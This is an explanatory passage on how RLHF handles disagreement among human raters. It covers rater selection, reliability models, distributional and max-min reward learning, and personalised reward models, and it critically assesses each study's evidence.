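Random choice can't explain the difference between the people and the models, though. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The comparison relies on another language model to classify the responses, and that model correctly classified 80–91% of responses whose values the researchers already knew.

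Preference datasets usually get their candidate responses by asking a model the same question several times. On average, only 15% of four-response sets produced this way contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival response. Raters with traditional values would therefore have no traditional option for about 85% of questions, and recruiting more of these raters wouldn't change that.

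PRISM's responses came from 21 models, but Zhang and colleagues found that four standard training methods all struggled to learn traditional or survival values from them. The researchers instead asked a single model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60% and with a survival response to 53%, and all four methods learned these values much better than they had from PRISM's responses.

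This is strong evidence about those two dimensions, which the researchers chose because any adequate dataset should at least cover them. It doesn't show that the same prompt would bring out differences over other things, such as humour or how much detail people want. A model's version of a traditional answer may also differ from what traditional people would write.

The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. Ten answers are enough to show that people disagree on a question, but they give only a rough estimate of the proportions because the margin of error is about 31 percentage points.

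### What the raters are for

Raters don't always stand for a wider population, although the advice so far about representative samples assumes they do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes that raters can serve and argues that each calls for different people.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. Under *evidence*, they help the designers find out a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have a right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, and the designers should accept their decision even if they disagree.

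| Purpose | Whom to recruit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Is this medication dosage correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? |
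| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won a disputed election? |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT mainly as extension, since Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences. By that standard, a small team with detailed instructions and a shared chat room was a sensible choice, and its lack of diversity wasn't a flaw. The right test is whether the raters reproduce the designers' judgements. The early experiment by Ziegler and colleagues did poorly on this test. They gave their labelers instructions and about 100 examples, but agreed with them on only 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% about summaries, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of four responses at random.

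Another advantage of extension is that designers remain clearly responsible for what the system does. Coyne thinks that companies have a legitimate interest in their product's style and that nobody else has a strong claim to decide it. One objection is that a handful of people then make choices that affect millions, which matters little for tone but a good deal for politics.

Who the raters should be depends on what their ratings are meant to be evidence of. To estimate a community's opinion, researchers need raters in the same proportions as the community, or weights that correct the imbalance. To check medication dosages, they need expertise, and three pharmacists are more useful than a representative sample of a thousand people. To find out whether a response could harm someone, they need raters who differ in a wide range of relevant ways, even if the proportions are wrong. If one rater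 recognises a harm that everyone else missed, that observation is useful however rare the rater's background is, but a majority vote would discard it.

The claim that raters have the authority to decide how a model should behave is the hardest to support. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature", whose authority depends on random selection and on the designers' willingness to be bound by its decisions. PRISM and Community Alignment come closer to this than InstructGPT did, but their participants gave opinions and had no power over any company. Kirk and colleagues call such participation "thin", and note that people might reach different conclusions if they could discuss the questions as a group. Reweighting is also harder to justify here. In the opening example, it makes each member of group Y count four times as much as a member of group X, which is normal in an opinion poll but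 odd in a legislature.

Low agreement between raters is a warning sign if they are extending the designers' judgement or reporting a fact. If they represent a divided population, an accurate sample should show low agreement, and removing the people who disagree would make it less representative. Coyne warns that a company might select raters who agree with its staff and then present their choices as the public's, which would make the company look less responsible for the system's behaviour than it is.

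Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate questions, each with its own raters. A company could ask trained staff about tone, pharmacists about dosages and a representative panel about politics. The reward model must still combine the answers, so someone has to decide how to trade one quality off against another. Coyne suggests treating that as another question of whose judgement should count, but doesn't say which of the three purposes should settle it.

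## Training methods that account for differences between raters

Developers who know which rater gave each answer can add a term for the rater to the reward model. In one kind of method, this term represents how reliable the rater is, on the assumption that everyone wants the same thing but some people report it more accurately. In the other kind, it represents what the rater wants. Both kinds of model can fit the same answers, but they have very different consequences for people in a minority.

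### Reliability models

The simplest reliability model gives each rater $j$ a consistency parameter $\beta_j$, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\hat P[\text{rater } j \text{ prefers clip 1}]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

If the hopping robot's clip has a reward 1.5 higher than the other clip's, a rater with $\beta_j=1$ picks it 82% of the time, as in the standard model. A rater with $\beta_j=2$ picks it 95% of the time, and one with $\beta_j=0.2$ only 57% of the time. A rater with $\beta_j=0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative value tends to pick the worse clip. The parameter also sets how much each rater influences the fit. When two clips currently have equal rewards, an answer from the rater with $\beta_j=2$ moves the estimate ten times as strongly as one from the rater with $\beta_j=0.2$.

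*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also describes an older alternative, Crowd-BT, which gives each rater a fixed probability of reporting the answer that fits the shared scores. A rater with a probability of 0.9 reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the choice, so Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes press the wrong key. The consistency parameter $\beta_j$ suits raters who don't look closely, because a rater with a low positive $\beta_j$ makes most mistakes on close calls.

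The rewards and the consistency parameters have no natural scale. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that the formula contains only the product of $\beta_j$ and the reward difference, so doubling every reward and halving every $\beta_j$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Researchers have to fix the scale themselves, for example by setting the $\beta$ of one trusted rater to 1. Reversing the sign of every reward and every $\beta_j$ also leaves the predictions unchanged, but the raters who seemed reliable now appear to prefer the worse option. The data alone can't show which version is right, so researchers also have to assume that a particular rater, or most raters, can be trusted.

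The method also needs rater identifiers and several answers from each person. With 70 answers from each of ten people, researchers can see whose answers fit the rewards that best explain everyone else's. Without identifiers, they can use the same 700 answers to estimate only a single level of consistency for the whole group.

### Mistaking a minority for careless raters

Suppose 70% of raters like brief responses and choose the briefer of two 80% of the time. The other 30% like detail and choose the briefer one 20% of the time. Each model below has unlimited data, and the majority's $\beta$ is set to 1.

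| Model | Minority's $\beta$ | Reward advantage of the brief response |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | No rater term | 0.49 |
| Reliability, zero or above | 0 | 1.39 |
| Reliability, any sign | −1 | 1.39 |

The pooled model at least reflects the division of opinion. If $\beta$ cannot be negative, the best fit for the minority is zero, so their answers have no effect on the reward. If $\beta$ can be negative, the model treats every minority vote for detail as evidence for brevity. It also reproduces both groups' choices exactly, so checking its fit would not reveal the problem.

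*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* describes Crowd-BT as able to identify and correct systematically reversed answers from malicious annotators. This is useful when someone is sabotaging a task that has a right answer, but on questions of taste, the correction replaces some people's preferences with the opposite.

Most minorities disagree with the majority about some things and agree about others, so their estimated $\beta$ will usually be positive but low. Their answers then carry less weight even on questions they judge well. Liu and colleagues make the related point that a single parameter per rater is restrictive, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. They cite models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or depends on the rater's background. Using background calls for some caution, because a group with unusual preferences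 could be classified as unreliable.

Repeated questions and control questions would both reveal this mistake. A rater who prefers detailed answers will still reject gibberish in a control question, while a rater clicking at random will accept it half the time.

### One hundred scripted annotators

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, also treat disagreement as error, but they don't estimate anyone's reliability. Each record in their database contains two clips and an answer, but doesn't identify the rater. Their three-part method is meant to stop contradictory answers from making the predicted reward unstable during training, which can ruin the agent's performance.

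1. One neural network, the encoder, converts each situation and action into a bell-shaped probability distribution over a list of hidden numbers. A second network, the decoder, converts a sample from that distribution into a reward.
2. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a fixed standard one, so that the encoder departs from it only when the comparisons give strong reason to. The total loss is $\phi L_c+L_s$, where $L_s$ is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty and $L_c$ measures the distance from the standard distribution.
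3. Several reward models make predictions, and those whose distributions lie further from the standard one get more weight. With distances of 2, 1 and 1, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

Xue and colleagues interpret a large distance from the standard distribution as confidence, because a model with no information about an input would return that distribution. However, a model could also be confident and wrong. They set $\phi$ to 100, which is unusually strong. On a task with a running robot, raising $\phi$ from 1 to 10 improved the score from around 200 to 400, and raising it to 100 improved the score to nearly 600.

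They tested the method on six robot tasks by adding it to PEBBLE. For each task they created 100 scripted annotators, which all answered from the same true reward but differed in their *B-Pref* settings, such as short-sightedness and the share of answers reversed (between 0% and 20%). On a walking task, PEBBLE scored about 1,000 with a perfect simulated rater and roughly half that with the scripted annotators. The new method recovered almost all the loss. On another task, with a four-legged robot, PEBBLE failed to learn a workable gait, while the new method came close to the best possible performance.

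Xue and colleagues also varied the number of annotators on the running task, with five training runs per condition. With one flawed annotator, both the new method and PEBBLE did worse than with perfect feedback. With ten, the new method was clearly better than PEBBLE, and with 100 its advantage was larger.

This experiment provides evidence about mixtures of errors rather than rater diversity, because every annotator wants the robot to run in the same way. Each annotator is equally likely to answer any given question, and the reward model gets no information about which one did, so a pool of 100 behaves much like one program that picks new settings before each answer. A single annotator keeps the same flaws throughout, so the outcome depends on which flaws that annotator happened to get. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if 100 people wanted different gaits. It used no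 real people and scored the agents with the true reward rather than held-out raters.

### What a pooled reward model learns

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what the standard procedure learns when raters want different things. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or, possibly, the day of the week.

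In a hypothetical example, a population of two groups compares three options, A, B and C. The first group is 70% of the population and values them at 1, 0 and 0.6. The second group is the other 30% and values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. Everyone always chooses the option they value more.

| Option | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average share of comparisons won | Weighted average value | Value to the worse-off group |
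|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks options by the fourth column, their average share of wins against the alternatives. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as the option actually had. Because the predicted number of wins rises with an option's reward, an option with more wins needs a higher reward. Here the fitted rewards are about 0.58 for A, 0 for C and −0.58 for B. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any option any reward, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

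In this example, the Borda count and the weighted average both favour A. If everyone valued C at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the weighted average would favour C, by 0.8 to 0.7. But the first group would still prefer A to C and the second would still prefer B to C, so a pooled model trained on their choices would still rank A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. They also show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option.

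The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but the low-income minority badly needs the information. Comparisons record which answer each student prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grants.

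The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the table, the second group could pretend to prefer C to B, because C is the best result it can realistically get. With 30% of the population, the group would fall just short, since C's average share of wins would rise to 0.65, against 0.70 for A. C would win if the group made up more than a third of the population.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

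Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of values for each response instead of one number. In the simpler version of their method, distributional preference learning, the model gives response $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$\hat P[a \text{ preferred to } b]=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

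where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts agreement of about 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts about 64%. A second version divides the range of possible rewards into steps and learns a probability for each.

A wide distribution indicates that something unrecorded affects how people judge a response, but it doesn't show which people have which preferences. The formula also treats the two values as independent, although the same person judged both responses, so the distribution is only a rough guide to how opinion is divided.

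The main experiment used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on both kinds together without recording which was which. They measured the share of variation in reward that the responses themselves explained. With the first version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value indicated that the combined data lacked relevant information.

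The next test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. With the second version of the method, the figure was 32.1% when comparing average rewards and 13.4% when comparing a pessimistic value near the bottom of each distribution. Learning the distributions therefore helped against jailbreaks only when the comparison used the pessimistic value. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66.2% with either comparison, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

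The labels came from real people, unlike those used to test most methods in this area. But the hidden context was which question the crowdworkers had been asked, not who they were. The experiment doesn't test whether the method handles differences between raters, or whether the result would hold for raters who supplied no training data.

### Separate reward models and the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group of raters without needing to know in advance who belongs to which group. Training starts with a chosen number of reward models. Each rater is assigned to the model that best explains all of that person's answers, and each model is then refit to the raters assigned to it. These two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing.

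One language model must then serve everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues train it to maximise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Each training step finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. In the example with options A, B and C, training would settle on C.

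They also prove that a single reward model must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, by at least an amount that grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. The same pattern appeared in an experiment where GPT-4 played users with one of two opposite preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

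For the full method, GPT-4 simulated 60 training users and 20 held-out users for each of three pairs of groups. By the fourth round, every user had been assigned to the correct group. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the final language models by their win rates against the starting model, with GPT-4 judging according to each group's preferences.

| Pair of groups | Worst-off rule | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
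|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The minority group's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher with the worst-off method than with a pooled model trained on skewed data. But the worst-off method apparently trained on equal numbers from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the pooled model trained on balanced data (middle column), where the gains are 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these smaller gains could easily be noise. A good part of the benefit may come from balancing the data, which needs no new training method. The study had no human participants, and GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results.

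### Choosing a rule for combining preferences

The weighted average leads to A and the worst-off rule leads to C, although both start from the same values and group sizes. Choosing C instead of A lowers the value for each member of the larger group by 0.4 and raises it for each member of the smaller group by 0.6. Among 100 people, that is a total loss of 28 and a total gain of 18. Someone who cares about the total will choose A, while someone who thinks nobody should be left with nothing will choose C.

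More data cannot settle which rule to use, because the rules disagree even when the example assumes perfect knowledge of everyone's values. A bigger study could show that the first group is really 68% of the population, or that C is worth 0.62, and a large enough correction would change the result of a particular rule. Choosing between the rules would still require a judgement about how much one person's loss should count against another's gain.

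If the smaller group were 1% of the population, the worst-off rule would still pick C, taking 0.4 from each of 99 people to give 0.6 to one. Bad clustering could also put careless raters in a group of their own, and if that group were the worst off, the rule would train the model to satisfy them. The weighted average can leave a minority with nothing indefinitely.

*MPO* (2025) compares the worst-off rule with a method that maximises a weighted sum of several rewards. The weights in such a sum also have to be chosen. If each group in the example counts equally regardless of its size, A and B both score 0.5 and C wins with 0.6. C wins whenever the first group's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

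Comparisons also don't show the scale of each group's values. Suppose the second group's values are really 0, 2 and 1.2, because its members care twice as much. The weighted average for C becomes 0.78 and C beats A, yet the second group's choices would be the same as before. Even if its members sometimes made mistakes, a Bradley–Terry model could not separate how much people care from how consistently they answer, because only the product of the two appears in the formula. To compare one group's gains with another's, researchers need an assumption about scale or some evidence besides comparisons, such as what people would give up to get their way.

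Even with a more sophisticated formula, researchers have to choose how to handle differences between raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, showing that no single rule for combining preferences has all the properties people might want. Liu and colleagues point out, from a statistical perspective, that before fitting a richer model, researchers have to decide whether they are estimating an average reward, a reward for each subgroup, a personal reward or a robust compromise.

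Personalisation avoids part of the problem. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time could give A to the first group and B to the second, and everyone would get a value of 1. This doesn't work for shared outcomes, such as how a delivery robot behaves on a pavement. Personalisation also doesn't settle what the developer should refuse to provide to anyone.

### A hidden variable for each user

A personalised reward model needs a compact description of each user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a short list of numbers, $z$, inferred from a few of the user's own comparisons. The reward then depends on both $z$ and the response.

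An encoder reads the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over $z$. The reward model takes a sample from this distribution, together with a new response, and predicts that user's reward. Both networks train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_j)}\big[\log \hat P(\text{user } j\text{'s answers}\mid z)\big]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_j)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

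where $D_j$ is the set of user $j$'s comparisons and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term favours values of $z$ that predict the answers well. The second keeps the distribution close to a standard one, $p(z)$, so that a handful of answers doesn't produce an extreme description of anyone. After training, a new user answers a few questions, and the system adapts without retraining.

The scale problem also arises in practice, because different values of $z$ can produce rewards of very different sizes, which disrupts training a single agent for all users. Poddar and colleagues replace each outcome's raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer it to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. In effect, they assume that everyone's preferences span the same range.

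In the simulated robot tasks, different users wanted the robot to go to different places or put objects in different locations. A pooled reward model averaged these goals or learned only one, while the new method reached the right goal for each user much more often. For language models, the researchers used GPT-4's scores of responses to create two types of user, one who cares about helpfulness and one who cares about honesty. With GPT-2, a small language model, the new method predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

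Poddar and colleagues had removed the questions on which all types agreed, so a pooled model was unlikely to do much better than chance on the first test. The results show that the method can recover differences that the researchers built in, but not how much it would help with real people, who agree about many things. Every user was simulated, and the new users in the tests were of the same types as those in training. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of large, realistic datasets of varied preferences as a key limitation.

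Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method can fail without an obvious sign. The easiest way to minimise the penalty in the formula is to give every user the same distribution over $z$. If the reward model can explain most answers from the text alone, training may drift towards this solution and produce a pooled reward model that doesn't use $z$. On the data with four types of user, this happened at every penalty strength they tried. The method predicted 57.0% of choices with a Llama 3 model, and an ordinary pooled model predicted 57.1%.

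To prevent this, they give the encoder an imaginary opponent for each user, who gave the opposite answer to every question. An extra training term requires the opponent's average $z$ to be the mirror image of the user's, so the encoder has to distinguish them. Together with two other changes to the architecture, this raised accuracy to 61.6%. With two types of user, the gain over a pooled model was only about one percentage point. Kim and Kim, too, tested only simulated users.

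### Personal mixtures of shared preferences

The leading personalised reward models of 2025 and 2026 mostly use a simpler structure. *LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, assumes that people's preferences are mixtures of a few shared components. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives its formula as

$$r_j(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V w_j.$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of numbers that a pretrained language model uses to represent the prompt and response. The matrix $V$, shared by all users, turns this list into $K$ component scores. The weights $w_j$ describe how much user $j$ cares about each component. If the language model uses 4,096 numbers and $K$ is 5, the system has to learn only five numbers for a new user instead of 4,096.

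Suppose there are two components that happen to correspond to brevity and warmth. Response 1 scores 2 on brevity and 0 on warmth, and response 2 scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the responses rewards of 1.6 and 0.2, while a user with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gives them 0.2 and 0.9. In practice, the components are unlabeled, and different sets of components, with the weights adjusted to match, can give identical predictions. A component that helps the model fit therefore isn't necessarily a real human value.

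In one experiment, *LoRe* trained the shared components on 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 simulated users. It then gave the model nine comparisons from each of 1,000 new simulated users and tested it on unseen pairs. This is the right kind of test for a personalised model, because it separates performance on new questions from performance on new people. But the simulated preferences came from the scores of ten existing reward models, so they may fit the method's assumption of a few shared components better than real people's preferences would.

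*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a similar structure and tests it on users and prompts that were both absent from training. It draws on PRISM but could not use the dataset directly, because its method needs several people to judge the same prompt and PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. The researchers used a language model to judge personalised responses against ordinary ones, so the win rates measure how well the responses fit that model's estimate of each user's preferences.

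*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines shared components with an encoder like that of Poddar and colleagues. The encoder computes a new user's weights in one pass, with no further optimisation. The study reports accuracy separately for users who appeared in training and users who didn't, over five seeds.

The table lists the studies whose tests are clear enough to compare.

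| Study | Source of the preferences | Test on new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 100 scripted annotators with one shared reward | None |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Real crowdworkers answering two different questions | None by rater |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | GPT-4 playing 60 users per pair of groups | 20 more simulated users from the same groups |
| Poddar and colleagues | Simulated users, of two or four types in the main language tests | Simulated users of the same types |
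| Kim and Kim | Simulated users of two or four types | Simulated users of the same types |
| *LoRe*, main simulation | 1,000 simulated users | 1,000 more simulated users |

When these studies tested new raters, they used programs with the same makeup as the training raters, so the gains haven't been shown to hold for people whose ratings weren't used in training. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets make it possible to test this, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* names both as targets for this kind of model.

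### Data, privacy and unstable groups

The most practical objection to personalisation is that users won't want to answer questions. Poddar and colleagues report that two to eight answers from a fixed survey are enough in their language experiments. In their robot experiments, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* similarly argues that once shared components are in place, a new person needs only a short list of weights. Kim and Kim concede that users may find even this burdensome and unnecessary. Like Poddar and colleagues, they hope to learn preferences from ordinary conversation instead.

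Real answers are also noisier than most simulated ones. In the study of chatbot memory described earlier, participants repeated 68% of their choices after three days. If every choice were equally difficult, about one answer in five would have gone against the person's usual preference. That is roughly two of the nine comparisons that *LoRe* collects from a new user. Poddar and colleagues tested a similar level of noise by reversing a quarter of their simulated users' survey answers. Their method still beat a pooled model, and longer surveys made it more robust. When half the answers were reversed, they contained no information and the advantage disappeared.

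Poddar and colleagues point out that their method needs only a few comparisons from each user and no personal information such as age or gender. This is a privacy advantage over methods that use demographic profiles, but it doesn't make the user anonymous, because the inferred $z$ itself describes the person. In their plots, users with different preferences form separate clusters. The method is meant to separate users this way, but the same separation would let a company sort them by politics or religion if the questions touched on either. Storing $z$ on the user's own device would reduce this risk.

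Groupings can be unstable too. Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering put every simulated user in the right group within four rounds, but they had created two distinct groups and told the algorithm to look for two. Real people may not fall into neat types, given how much Ali and colleagues found ratings to vary within demographic groups. Poddar and colleagues avoid fixed groups by letting $z$ vary continuously, but $z$ can stop distinguishing users, which is why Kim and Kim add their mirror-image term. One simple check of stability is to split each person's answers in half, cluster each half separately, and count how many people are grouped with the same people both times.
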